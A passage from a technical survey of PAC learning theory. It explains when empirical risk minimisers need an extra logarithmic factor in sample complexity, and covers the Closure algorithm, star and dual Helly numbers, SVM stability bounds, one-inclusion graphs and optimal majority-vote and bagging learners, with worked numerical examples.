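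Auer and Ortner also proved that Closure needs at most (16/ε) · d ln d examples for every intersection-closed class with d ≥ 10, provided that δ is not extremely small. This bound has ln d in place of ln(1/ε). For some classes, they proved a bound with neither logarithm. At most d of the sample points labelled 1 are always enough to determine Closure's output. For a box, these can be the outermost points in each direction. The bound without a logarithm holds if these points can be chosen so that removing one of them from the sample leaves the others chosen. This is possible for boxes, for sets of at most d points, and for every intersection-closed class that Auer and Ortner found interesting. But they constructed a class of ten sets on four points for which it is impossible, and left open whether Closure can do without the logarithm for every intersection-closed class.

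*The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Darnstädt, 2014) proves that Closure needs no logarithmic factor in its number of examples. The proof treats the points inside and outside the target separately. Closure makes no mistakes on the outside points. It labels a point 0 whenever some consistent hypothesis does, so on the inside points it makes every mistake that any consistent hypothesis could make. The bound therefore holds even though Closure is the worst consistent learner on the inside points.

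This also restricts where other ERM learners can go wrong. Any point that a consistent hypothesis wrongly labels 0 lies in Closure's error region. The logarithm can therefore come only from points wrongly labelled 1, which is the kind of mistake the empty-last learner made.

If a class is closed under unions instead of intersections, we can swap the labels 0 and 1 and use the same argument to justify choosing the largest consistent set rather than the smallest.

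### Why a shrinking error region removes the logarithm

As the sample grows, Closure's output can only grow, and it always stays inside the target, so its error region can only shrink. Hanneke proves in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that any consistent learner with this property avoids the logarithm, even if its class is not intersection-closed.

Let A be the error region after the first m/2 examples, and let A′ be the region after all m. Suppose that k examples from the second half fall in A. They are independent draws from D restricted to A. Since A′ lies inside A and contains none of these k points, the general bound for consistent learners applies within A. It shows that A′ takes up at most a fraction of order

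(d ln(k/d) + ln(1/δ))/k

of the probability of A. Unless P(A) is already small enough, k is at least P(A) · m/4 with high probability. Multiplying the fraction by P(A) then cancels P(A), which leaves

P(A′) of order (d ln(k/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

The logarithm now contains k instead of m. By induction, P(A) is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m, so only on the order of d + ln(1/δ) of the second-half examples fall in A. For such a k, d ln(k/d) is itself at most of order d + ln(1/δ), and the logarithm disappears. With constants, the error is at most

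(68d + 16 ln(4/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The argument fails for the empty-last learner because its error region moves instead of shrinking. Once the sample contains the point that the learner last returned, the learner switches to another missing point, where it was previously right.

For Closure, Hanneke uses the fact that at most d sample points determine the output, and improves the bound to (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m. These are the resulting guarantees for the running example:

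| Bound | Where it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General bound from the earlier proof | every consistent learner, every class | 29,464 |
| Auer and Ortner, with ln d | Closure, intersection-closed classes with d ≥ 10 | 36,842 |
| Auer and Ortner, without a logarithm | Closure, classes with the additional property | 4,078 |
| Darnstädt | Closure, all intersection-closed classes | about 363,000 |
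| Hanneke | Closure, all intersection-closed classes | 30,127 |

Hanneke's log-free bound is slightly worse than the general bound for all consistent learners at ε = 0.01, but better at smaller ε. At ε = 0.001, it is about 301,000 examples, compared with 367,000 for the general bound. For boxes and sets of at most d points, the bound of 4,078 is already much lower, and direct arguments can give even lower bounds, such as 1,154 for sets of at most ten points.

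### Random tie-breaking

In the class of 99 one-point sets and the empty set, a learner that chooses at random among the consistent hypotheses does only slightly better than the empty-last learner, which is designed to choose badly. If all labels are 0 and k points are missing from the sample, k + 1 hypotheses fit, and only the empty set is right. The random learner therefore fails with probability k/(k + 1), the same expression as for proper learners without the empty set. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 it needs 605 examples, compared with 675 for the empty-last learner and 230 for the empty-first learner. As ε shrinks, the saving of about (ln 2)/ε examples becomes negligible compared with the ln(1/ε)/ε examples that the logarithm adds.

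An ERM learner that chooses at random also needs the logarithmic factor for sets of at most d points. As long as at least d points are missing from the sample, a random set of at most d of them has at least d/2 members on average. The calculation for sets of exactly d points then applies, with about d/(4ε) equally likely points.

Choosing at random among the hypotheses that fit the sample works much better when the domain is much larger. Suppose H contains the one-point sets on 10,000 points, D is uniform on only 99 of these points, and the target is the set containing one of the other points. After 230 examples, about ten of the 99 points have not appeared, but more than 9,900 one-point sets fit the sample, and nearly all of them have error zero. A random choice fails about once in a thousand samples. With a domain of only 99 points and the empty set as the target, it would fail about 90%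 of the time.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) studies the random learner because its output reveals little about the sample. For one-point sets on N points, the paper bounds the information revealed by two bits when the sample has at most N/2 examples, and states that the learner needs only on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε examples. That statement depends on the sample-size condition, because if N is close to 1/ε, the lower bound for proper learners applies and the number of examples needed grows like ln(1/ε)/ε.

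A recent theorem shows that random tie-breaking can also cost a different logarithm. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, considers examples that are lists of instances. The learner sees the binary label of every instance in a list, but a prediction counts as correct only if it gets the whole list right. The best learner's sample complexity is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, however long the lists are. A uniformly random ERM learner can need on the order of

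d · log(T)/ε

examples at constant confidence, where T is the maximum list length.

The construction uses d blocks of instances, and each block contains every binary code of length q = ⌊log₂ T⌋. A hypothesis assigns the label 1 to at most one code per block, and the target labels everything 0. Each block has a rare list for each bit position, containing all the block's codes with a 1 in that position. Seeing a list rules out the codes on it. If a list is missing from the sample, about half of the block's remaining codes would cause a mistake on that list, and the random learner makes such a mistake with probability at least 1/3. The learner therefore has to see most of the dq rare lists, which have total probability 8ε.

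For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and lists of up to 1,024 instances, Li's proof shows that the random learner fails with probability at least 1/8 after 312 examples. With lists of up to about a million instances, the same holds after 625 examples. The logarithm in this theorem comes from the length of the lists, not from ε, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary binary classification, where each example is a single instance. In that setting, the one-point sets show that random tie-breaking can increase the number of examples needed by a factor of order ln(1/ε).

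## Classes and distributions for which the logarithm disappears

The empty-last learner needs the extra logarithm because its class contains, for every unseen point, a hypothesis that differs from the target at that point alone. If a class contains such hypotheses for only a limited number of points, no ERM learner needs a factor that keeps growing like ln(1/ε). Other classes, most importantly half-spaces, contain them for arbitrarily many points but still have some ERM learner that avoids the logarithm.

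### The star number

Points x₁, …, x_k form a star set if H contains a central hypothesis h₀ and hypotheses h₁, …, h_k such that each h_i differs from h₀ at x_i and at none of the other points. The star number s of H is the size of its largest star set, or infinity if there is no largest one. Hanneke and Yang introduced the star number in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), a study of learners that choose which labels to request. Every shattered set is a star set, so s is at least d, but no function of d bounds s from above.

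Thresholds have star number 2. If one point lies on each side of the central threshold, moving the threshold past either point changes only that point's label. Among any three points, two lie on the same side, and any threshold that changes the farther one's label also changes the nearer one's.

The star number s is infinite for both intervals and half-planes. For intervals, the central interval can miss all the points, and each point's partner can be a tiny interval around it. For half-planes, any number of points can lie on a circle, with the central half-plane containing none of them and each partner containing exactly one.

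Intervals of width at least w, on instances between 0 and 1, are an intermediate case. Points spaced slightly more than w/2 apart form a star set, because an interval of width w centred on one of them contains none of the others. The star number lies between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, while d stays at 2 for small w.

Few infinite classes have a finite star number s. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) cites Hanneke's result that H has at most 2^(sL) members. Here L is the Littlestone dimension of H, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. An infinite class with finite s, such as thresholds, must therefore have infinite L.

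### A bound for every consistent learner

Hanneke proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits m examples has error at most of order

(d ln(min(s, m)/d) + ln(1/δ))/m,

where the first logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller. The general bound has ln(m/d) in its place. If s is finite, the logarithm stops growing once m exceeds s.

The proof splits the sample in half. The survivors are the hypotheses that fit the first half, and R is the region where at least two survivors disagree. The target is a survivor, so every survivor is correct outside R.

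At most s examples determine R. Some smallest subset of the first half leaves the same survivors as the whole half. Dropping any point from this subset admits a new hypothesis, which must differ from the target at that point and agree with it on the rest of the subset. The subset is therefore a star set centred on the target, so it has at most s points. R can also only shrink as the sample grows, so the argument that removed the logarithm for the Closure algorithm applies to R with s in place of d, and P(R) is at most of order (s + ln(1/δ))/m.

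As in that argument, we apply the general bound within R to the k examples from the second half that fall in R. This gives an error of order (d ln(k/d) + ln(1/δ))/m, now for every hypothesis that fits the whole sample. Since k is at most of order s + ln(1/δ), the logarithm is essentially ln(s/d), and the remainder is included in the ln(1/δ) term.

Hanneke's explicit version of the bound has large constants. For the class of all labellings of ten points, where s = d = 10, it requires about 82,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.01, whereas the general bound requires 29,464. It requires fewer examples than the general bound only when ε is below about 3 × 10^(−10).

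### When some ERM learner must pay

For the lower bound, Hanneke takes a star set of about min(s, 1/ε) points and makes its centre the target. All but one of the points have probability ε, and the remaining point has the rest. As long as a rare point is missing from the sample, its partner fits and has error ε. By the coupon-collector argument, with fewer than about ln(min(s, 1/ε))/(2ε) examples, such a hypothesis exists more than half the time. Together with the lower bounds for all learners, this shows that the worst consistent hypothesis can have error of order at least

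(d + ln(min(s, m)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

For a fixed class and a fixed δ, a guarantee of order 1/m therefore holds for all consistent learners exactly when s is finite. When s is infinite, the best such guarantee is of order ln(m)/m.

### Two classes with the same d and s

Hanneke's upper and lower bounds still differ. Ignoring the confidence term, the upper bound contains d ln(s/d) and the lower bound contains d + ln s. For d = 10 and s = 999, these are 46.0 and 16.9. Hanneke notes that no formula in d and s alone can close this gap, because some classes meet the upper bound and others meet the lower.

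Two classes with the same VC dimension d and star number s can require different numbers of examples. Consider two classes on 999 points. The first contains all sets of at most ten points. The second allows every labelling of nine special points, combined with at most one further point labelled 1. Both have d = 10 and s = 999, since all the points form a star set around the empty set. At ε = δ = 0.01, the learner that returns a largest consistent set needs about 5,500 examples for the first class. The second class has only 512 × 991 hypotheses, so the union bound over hypotheses guarantees that 1,775 examples suffice for every consistent learner.

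In *Localization of VC Classes* (2016), Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke improve the upper bound in some cases by using the growth function together with s. They also propose a different measure, based on how many well-separated labellings H has near the best hypothesis. They prove that this measure controls the error of ERM under bounded noise, where the best possible rule is in H and every label is wrong with probability at most some constant below 1/2. Under regularity conditions, they also prove a lower bound with the same measure. These results do not settle the noise-free case, for which Bousquet and colleagues still quoted Hanneke's two bounds, with the gap between them, in 2020.

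Bounded noise also changes how ERM compares with other learners. Hanneke proves that, under bounded noise, the best guarantee of any learner is of order 1/m if s is finite and ln(m)/m if s is infinite. The logarithm appears because noise can make an ordinary point look like an exception. Suppose the target differs from the centre at one of about 1/ε equally likely points. Without noise, seeing that point once identifies it, but with noise the learner has to see each point about ln(1/ε) times, or some ordinary point will probably have mostly wrong labels. For a fixed class with infinite s, choosing a better learner than ERM therefore improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor as m grows.

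### The disagreement coefficient

The star number describes the worst distribution, while the disagreement coefficient θ measures the same effect for a particular distribution and target. Let P(r) be the probability that at least one hypothesis in H with true error at most r misclassifies a random example. Then θ(r₀) is the largest value of P(r)/r over all r > r₀, or 1 if that value is less than 1.

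In the 1980s, Kenneth Alexander studied essentially this quantity under the name "capacity function". Giné and Koltchinskii (2006), in *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes*, used it to sharpen error bounds for ERM. In the realizable case, their bound for every consistent learner is of order

(d ln θ(d/m) + ln(1/δ))/m.

Their method divides the class into slices of hypotheses with similar errors and applies Talagrand's concentration inequality to each slice. In his 2009 dissertation, Hanneke gave a simpler proof that splits the sample, and he later adapted it to the star number.

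For thresholds and a continuous distribution, θ is at most 2, because a threshold with error at most r can be wrong only within probability r on either side of the target. For intervals under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], θ also depends on the target. If the target has width w, intervals with error below w must overlap it, so intervals with error at most r < w can be wrong only near its two endpoints, in a region of total length at most 4r. Once r reaches w, a tiny interval anywhere has a small enough error, so the region covers all of [0, 1]. So θ is at most the larger of 4 and 1/w. For a target of width 0.1, θ is at most 10 and the logarithm in the bound stays below 2.4. If the target is empty, θ(r₀) is 1/r₀ and the usual ln(m/d) returns.

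The largest value of θ(r₀) over all distributions and targets is min(s, 1/r₀), so if the star number s is infinite, some problems have arbitrarily large disagreement coefficients.

### Half-spaces under log-concave distributions

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies are examples. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, consider half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. They prove that, for d ≥ 4 and any log-concave distribution with mean zero, every consistent learner succeeds with a number of examples of order

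(d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The disagreement coefficient θ is too crude to give this result. A half-space close to the target differs from it only in a thin wedge, but the wedges for all nearby half-spaces together cover a much larger region. For the uniform distribution on a ball, θ is at least of order √d when ε is small, so the bound of Giné and Koltchinskii still has a factor of min(ln d, ln(1/ε)).

Balcan and Long's proof assumes that the distribution is isotropic, meaning that it has mean zero and the identity as its covariance matrix. A linear change of coordinates extends the result to the other cases. The proof uses the fact that if two half-spaces meet at a small angle α, all but a small fraction of the wedge where they disagree lies within a distance proportional to α of either boundary.

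The proof then treats learning as if it happened in rounds. Once all remaining hypotheses have error of order 2^(−k), the next round uses only the examples in a band of width proportional to 2^(−k) around the boundary of one of them. Reducing the error within the band to a constant is enough to halve the overall error. By the general bound, this requires on the order of d + ln(1/δ) examples from the band, regardless of ε. The band has probability of order 2^(−k), so the round requires about 2^k times as many examples in total. This total doubles from one round to the next, so the last round, where 2^k is about 1/ε, accounts for most of the examples.

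Requiring the same confidence in every round would add a small extra term to the sample bound. Balcan and Long avoid this by letting later rounds fail with higher probability, since raising confidence takes the most examples in those rounds. The rounds exist only in the proof, and the result holds for any half-space that fits the whole sample.

They also prove a matching lower bound for every log-concave distribution with a full-rank covariance matrix. On Gaussian data, for example, any two consistent learners of these half-spaces therefore need the same number of examples up to a constant factor. Hanneke later derived the same upper bound from a general theorem that uses a well-chosen part of the region of disagreement instead of the whole region.

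### The dual Helly number

Half-spaces have an infinite star number, so when the distribution is unrestricted, the number of examples some ERM learner needs includes the logarithmic factor. Whether this is true of every proper learner depends on a different property of the class.

Helly's theorem states that if finitely many convex sets in n-dimensional space have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. Bousquet and colleagues use an analogous property of hypothesis classes. The dual Helly number of H is the smallest k such that, whenever no hypothesis in H fits a set of labelled points, some k or fewer of those points cannot all be fitted by any one hypothesis either. For half-planes and finite samples, k is 4. If no line separates the 1s from the 0s, then some four or fewer of the points cannot be separated either, such as three 1s forming a triangle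 with a 0 inside it.

A related quantity, the hollow star number, is the size of the largest star set whose centre is missing from H. More precisely, H does not produce the central labelling of these points but does produce every labelling that differs from it at exactly one point. The star number and the hollow star number can be very different:

| Class | d | Star number | Hollow star number |
|---|---|---|---|
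| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99 one-point sets and the empty set | 1 | 99 | 2 |
| 100 one-point sets | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite | 3 |
| Half-planes | 3 | infinite | 4 |
| Half-spaces in n ≥ 2 dimensions | n + 1 | infinite | n + 2 |

Bousquet and colleagues prove that the dual Helly number equals the hollow star number if the former is finite, or if H is closed. Closed means that every infinite set of labelled points that H cannot fit has a finite subset that H cannot fit. Let k be the common value. If k is finite, some proper learner succeeds with a number of examples of order

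k²(d ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε,

while every proper learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε when ε ≤ 1/k. If k is infinite, every proper learner needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε examples for arbitrarily small values of ε. Under these conditions, then, a proper learner can avoid ln(1/ε) exactly when k is finite.

The learner behind the upper bound trains k + 1 hypotheses on overlapping parts of the sample and takes their majority vote. The vote may lie outside H, but some hypothesis in H agrees with it wherever at most one of the k + 1 differs from it, and the learner outputs that hypothesis. If the output is wrong at a point, at least two of the k + 1 are wrong there too. The proof bounds the probability that both hypotheses in a pair are wrong, and the number of pairs contributes the factor k². The output need not fit the sample. Bousquet and colleagues also give a version whose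 output does, which makes it an ERM learner, but its bound has k³ in place of k².

This learner only needs H to contain the required substitute for the vote, which is a weaker condition than a finite dual Helly number. Half-spaces satisfy it with k = n + 2. A proper learner can sometimes avoid the logarithm even when the condition fails. For the one-point sets on 1, 2, 3, … without the empty set, the hollow star number is 2, but no one-point set can stand in for the vote of three different ones. A proper learner still avoids the logarithm if, whenever all labels are 0, it returns the point just after the largest point in the sample. Bousquet and colleagues leave open whether the hollow star number alone determines, for every class, whether a proper learner can avoid the logarithm.

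### The support vector machine

The general bound is of little practical use for half-spaces. In nine dimensions k is 11, so k² ln k is about 290, far more than ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 at ε = 0.01. The support vector machine (SVM) does much better. Given a sample that some hyperplane separates, it returns the separating hyperplane whose distance to the nearest sample points is largest, so it is an ERM learner with a particular tie-breaking rule.

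At most n + 1 sample points determine the SVM's output in n dimensions, and removing any other example leaves it unchanged. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this to bound the average error. Draw m + 1 examples and set one aside at random. An SVM trained on the rest can misclassify it only if it is one of the n + 1 determining points, so the expected error is at most

(n + 1)/(m + 1).

According to a note by Chervonenkis, this result dates from 1966. In nine dimensions, it guarantees an expected error of 0.01 with 999 examples. Guaranteeing the same error with 99% confidence takes 99,999 examples if we apply Markov's inequality to the expected error alone. In 2020, Bousquet and colleagues settled an open question by proving that the SVM has an error bound of order (n + ln(1/δ))/m.

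Their theorem covers any consistent learner whose output depends on at most ℓ examples and does not change when other examples are removed. The argument divides the sample into 2ℓ blocks of nearly equal size. The determining examples lie in at most ℓ of the blocks, so training on some choice of ℓ blocks gives the same output as training on the whole sample. The other ℓ blocks then serve as about m/2 fresh test examples, all of which the output classifies correctly. For a fixed choice of blocks, a hypothesis with error above ε passes this test with probability at most about e^(−εm/2). There are at most 4^ℓ ways to choose the blocks, and a union bound gives an error below

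(2/(m − 2ℓ)) · (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Without stability, the union bound would have to run over all choices of ℓ examples out of m, whose number grows with m and brings back the logarithm.

For half-spaces in nine dimensions, ℓ = d = 10, and 3,714 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.01. The general bound gives 29,464, and every learner needs at least 608. The theorem also covers the Closure algorithm, for which it reduces Hanneke's figure of 30,127 to 3,714.

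Another ERM learner for half-spaces does pay the logarithm, multiplied by the dimension. Place points on the curve (t, t², …, t⁹). A half-space labels such a point 1 according to the sign of a polynomial in t of degree at most nine. For any four of the points, t₁ to t₄, the polynomial η − (t − t₁)² · … · (t − t₄)² is positive at those four and, for small enough η > 0, negative at all the others. Suppose that the true labels are all 0 and that slightly fewer than 4/ε points are equally likely. A learner that labels four unseen points 1 whenever it can has error above ε until fewer than four points are missing from the sample. For δ = 0.01, this gives:

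| ε | The bad learner needs at least | The SVM needs at most | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,450 | 3,714 | 29,464 |
| 0.0001 | about 432,000 | about 369,000 | about 4.39 million |
| 0.000001 | about 61.6 million | about 36.9 million | about 580 million |

At ε = 0.01 we cannot tell from the figures which learner is better. At ε = 0.0001 and below, the SVM provably needs fewer examples, and the ratio keeps growing like ln(1/ε). The perceptron's output can depend on far more than n + 1 examples, so the stability theorem gives it no comparable guarantee.

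## Learners that remove the remaining logarithms

In the realizable case, any ERM learner can be made optimal up to a constant by running it on three separate thirds of the sample and taking a majority vote of the three outputs on each new instance. This was proved only in 2026, after more than thirty years of work on other learners. The resulting classifier can fall outside H, so the lower bounds for proper learners do not apply. In the agnostic case, ERM is already optimal for the worst value of L*, but it is suboptimal by logarithmic factors when L* is small, and removing them requires a different kind of learner.

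### The one-inclusion graph

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found the first learner without the logarithm in 1994, though only for the average error. To predict the label of a new instance from m labelled examples, the learner lists all the labellings that H produces on these m + 1 instances. These labellings are the vertices of the one-inclusion graph, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one instance. The learner gives every edge a direction in advance. The m known labels leave at most two labellings possible. If only one is left, the learner predicts the label it gives the new instance. If two are left, an edge joins them, and the learner chooses the labelling that the edge points to.

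Let each of the m + 1 instances take a turn as the new one. The learner makes a mistake exactly when the edge in question leaves the true labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any set of vertices has at most d times as many edges among its members as it has members. By a theorem of Philip Hall, we can then direct the edges so that at most d of them leave any vertex. All m + 1 instances are equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is at most

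d/(m + 1).

For thresholds the graph is a path, and if all its edges point the same way, at most one edge leaves each vertex. For the 100 one-point sets without the empty set, the graph is a star with the all-0 labelling at its centre, unless the instances cover all 100 points. Pointing every edge at the centre gives the improper learner from earlier, which predicts 0 when all known labels are 0.

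In the running example (d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01), 999 examples give an expected error of 0.01. The learner is rarely practical, because the graph for these 1,000 instances can have about 2.7 × 10^23 vertices. It also doesn't directly guarantee low error with high confidence. Getting that guarantee by repeating the learner on fresh batches and testing the results takes on the order of (d/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples, so d and ln(1/δ) are multiplied instead of added.

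Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion learner has the optimal bound. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2023 result refuted this. For some classes and some choices of directions, the learner's error is of order d/(δm) with probability at least δ, which is no better than the bound from Markov's inequality. However, a majority vote over one-inclusion predictions from many prefixes of the sample reaches the optimal bound.

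### Votes among ERM outputs

Simon started the other line of work in 2015 by letting ERM outputs vote. Suppose h is wrong on a region A, and an ERM learner trains g on m examples that are independent of h. As in the argument for shrinking error regions, applying the general bound for consistent learners within A shows that both are wrong with probability at most of order

(d ln(P(A)m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

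If h is also an ERM output, P(A) is at most of order (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m, so the logarithm shrinks to about ln ln(m/d). A majority vote of three is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, so the bound with ln ln(m/d) also applies to its error. With 2K − 1 voters, at least K must be wrong, which replaces the logarithm with one iterated K times, but the constant grows like 4^K · √K.

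Simon trained the three voters on nested samples: the first third, the first two thirds and the whole sample. This gives the second and third voters more data than separate thirds would, but Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that for some ERM learners the nesting increases the error by a factor of ln ln(m/d). In their example, H consists of unions of up to 2d intervals, and the target is empty. The bad learner labels 1 some long intervals that contain no points from its whole sample. It also finds long intervals that contain no points from the first half of its sample, and labels 1 the pieces of them that contain no points from the second half either. When it trains on the first two thirds, the first half of its sample is the first third, so it picks pieces of the same long intervals that the first voter labelled 1. These two voters are both wrong on those pieces and outvote the third.

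Hanneke removed the last logarithmic factor by using overlapping samples. His learner divides the sample into quarters, numbered 0 to 3, and trains three groups of hypotheses, each on a different pair from quarters 1, 2 and 3. Each hypothesis also trains on part of quarter 0, which the learner divides recursively in the same way.

The proof is by induction. Assume that the vote within group 1 has an error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m. Quarter 1 is independent of this group, so only on the order of d + ln(1/δ) of its examples fall where the group's vote is wrong. The logarithm in Simon's bound is then a constant. All hypotheses in groups 2 and 3 fit quarter 1, so they are rarely wrong where group 1's vote is wrong. When the overall vote is wrong, the vote of at least one group is wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the hypotheses in the other two groups. The overall error is therefore at most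 12 times the average probability that a group's vote and a hypothesis from another group are both wrong. With a large enough constant in the assumed bound, this completes the induction.

For m = 65,536, this takes 6,561 hypotheses. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proves that bagging, a much older method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging trains each hypothesis on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the sample. Larsen shows that 18 ln(2m/δ) hypotheses are enough, which is 295 for m = 65,536 and δ = 0.01, and that each can be trained on between 0.02m and m examples.

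Hanneke's induction needs a large part of the sample that a whole group of hypotheses has not used. It does not work for bagging, because even a modest number of random subsamples together contain nearly every example. Larsen instead compares the vote with an average over all possible subsamples. The error of bagging is at most 1/m plus the probability that no more than two-thirds of the hypotheses in this average are correct.

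### Why three separate thirds are enough

Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that the majority vote of three ERM outputs, each trained on a separate third of the sample, has an expected error of order d/m. Their high-confidence bound still contained a double logarithm, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026).

Let p(x) be the probability, over a random third of the sample, that the learner's output is wrong at x. The expected error of one output is the mean of p(x) over x drawn from D. Outputs from different thirds are independent, so two of them are both wrong at x with probability p(x)², and the expected overlap of their error regions is the mean of p(x)². The majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three outputs are wrong. There are three pairs of outputs, so the vote's expected error is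 at most three times the mean of p(x)².

Squaring helps most when the learner's mistakes are spread over many points. An example is the uniform distribution on 99 points with the empty set as the target, and a learner that returns a random point missing from its sample until none is missing. A single output has an error above 0.01 until all 99 points have appeared. But the probability that two of three outputs are the same point is at most 3/99, so their majority vote has zero error at least 96% of the time, whatever the sample size.

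The empty-last learner is harder to correct because it always returns the lowest-numbered missing point, so voters trained on different thirds of the data often return the same one. For small ε and δ = 0.1, the vote needs about 8.1/ε examples on the corresponding uniform distribution. At ε = 0.01 the vote needs about 800 examples, more than the 675 for a single empty-last learner, because each voter trains on only a third of the data. At ε = 0.000001 the vote needs 8.1 million examples, compared with 16.1 million for the single learner.

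#### The tail bound

The proof has to show that p cannot be large on a large region. Fix a number a between 0 and 1, let G be the set of instances where p(x) > a, and let β be its probability. On average, the learner's output is wrong on more than a fraction a of G. With probability at least a/2, then, it is wrong on more than a fraction a/2 of G, since otherwise the average would be at most a. But about βm/3 of the learner's examples fall in G, and its output fits them all. By the general bound for consistent learners, such a large error within G has probability at most

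2 · (26/a)^(2d) · e^(−aβm/48).

This must be at least a/2, which limits β:

β ≤ (480/(am)) · (d ln(e/a) + 1).

The instances that the learner gets wrong more than half the time, for example, have total probability at most of order d/m.

The mean of p² is the integral of 2a · P(p > a) over a from 0 to 1. The factor 2a cancels the 1/a in the tail bound, which leaves

mean of p² ≤ (960/m) · ∫ (d ln(e/a) + 1) da = 960(2d + 1)/m ≤ 2,880d/m.

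The expected error of the vote is therefore at most 8,640d/m. For a single learner, the expected error is the mean of p, which is the integral of P(p > a) without the factor 2a. The 1/a then remains, and its integral from d/m to 1 is already ln(m/d).

#### From the average to high confidence

To bound the error with high confidence, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the q-th moment of the overlap, meaning the expected value of its q-th power. This equals the mean of p(x₁, …, x_q)², where p(x₁, …, x_q) is the probability that one output is wrong at all q of these independent test points. They add the points one at a time. Given mistakes at the earlier points, the probability of a mistake at the next one obeys the same kind of tail bound, with an extra term that depends on how unlikely the earlier mistakes were. Each new point therefore contributes a factor of order 1/m to a suitably weighted mean,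 and the q-th root of the moment is at most of order (d + q)/m. Taking q close to ln(1/δ) and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

10^7 · (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

Rawal first found a longer proof. He and Zhivotovskiy then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to look for other proofs, and one of its attempts led to this recursion.

The theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension, every realizable distribution and every deterministic tie-breaking rule. A vote over three runs of the worst ERM learner therefore does as well, up to a constant, as the best learner of any kind. But the proved constant is so large that in the running example the bound requires 14.6 billion examples, compared with 29,464 for a single ERM output. The bound for the vote is smaller only when ε is below about 10^(−2,200,000), so the theorem gives no reason to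 prefer the vote at practical accuracies.

The table compares the voting learners for m = 65,536 and δ = 0.01:

| Learner | Hypotheses | Examples for each | Order of the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ERM output | 1 | m | (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m |
| Simon, nested thirds | 3 | m/3, 2m/3 and m | (d ln ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m |
| Hanneke | 6,561 | about 2m/3 | (d + ln(1/δ))/m |
| Bagging | 295 | 0.02m to m | (d + ln(1/δ))/m |
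| Separate thirds | 3 | m/3 | (d + ln(1/δ))/m |

### The cost of training

*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) points out that the proofs for Hanneke's learner, bagging and the vote of three all require each hypothesis to be trained on a constant fraction of the sample. Training therefore takes a long time if ERM is slow on large samples. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) constructs an optimal learner that never runs ERM on more than 550d examples at a time, which is 5,500 in the running example.

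The learner runs boosting on several large, overlapping subsamples. Boosting trains a series of hypotheses, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones misclassified. The learner then picks one hypothesis at random from each series and takes a majority vote. The number of ERM runs grows only like a product of two logarithms, but the learner also has to test every new hypothesis on a large part of the sample.

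Whether this saves time depends on the ERM learner. Høgsgaard describes data in the plane on which bagging with the perceptron takes on the order of m² steps, because one point makes the perceptron pass over the data about m times. Training on 1,650 examples at a time reduces the total to about m ln² m steps. If ERM takes time proportional to the sample size, running it three times, each on a third of the data, takes less time.

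### What ERM loses when L* is small

The agnostic lower bound in terms of L*, given earlier as a number of examples, corresponds to an excess error of order

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

The guarantee for every ERM learner is of order

√(L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

For some classes, no proper learner can avoid the extra factors on the d-parts, which are √ln(1/L*) in the first term and ln(m/d) in the second. The earlier example of sets of exactly d points showed this for ln(m/d) when L* = 0. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy use the same kind of class to prove it for √ln(1/L*) when L* is between a constant times d ln(m/d)/m and a small constant.

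The construction uses about d/L* points, all with true label 0. Each hypothesis labels exactly d of them 1 and is wrong only at those points. Most points have slightly more than average probability, but d light points have slightly less, so the best hypothesis labels the light points 1. A proper learner has to find them, and it does best by choosing the d points that appear least often in the sample.

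Suppose d = 10 and there are 1,000 points and 100,000 examples. Each point appears about 100 times, give or take 10. By chance, the ten rarest of the ordinary points appear about 77 times or fewer, so a light point with an expected count of 90 does not stand out. In general, the learner picks many ordinary points unless the light ones are lighter by a margin that includes a factor of √ln(1/L*). An improper learner can return the empty set and make no mistakes.

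Every ERM learner pays the extra factor on this class, so a better tie-breaking rule cannot remove it.

### Pairs that disagree

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* also gives the first learner that provably beats ERM in the agnostic setting. The learner checks whether any two hypotheses that are nearly optimal on the sample disagree on more than about an L*/ln(1/L*) fraction of the instances.

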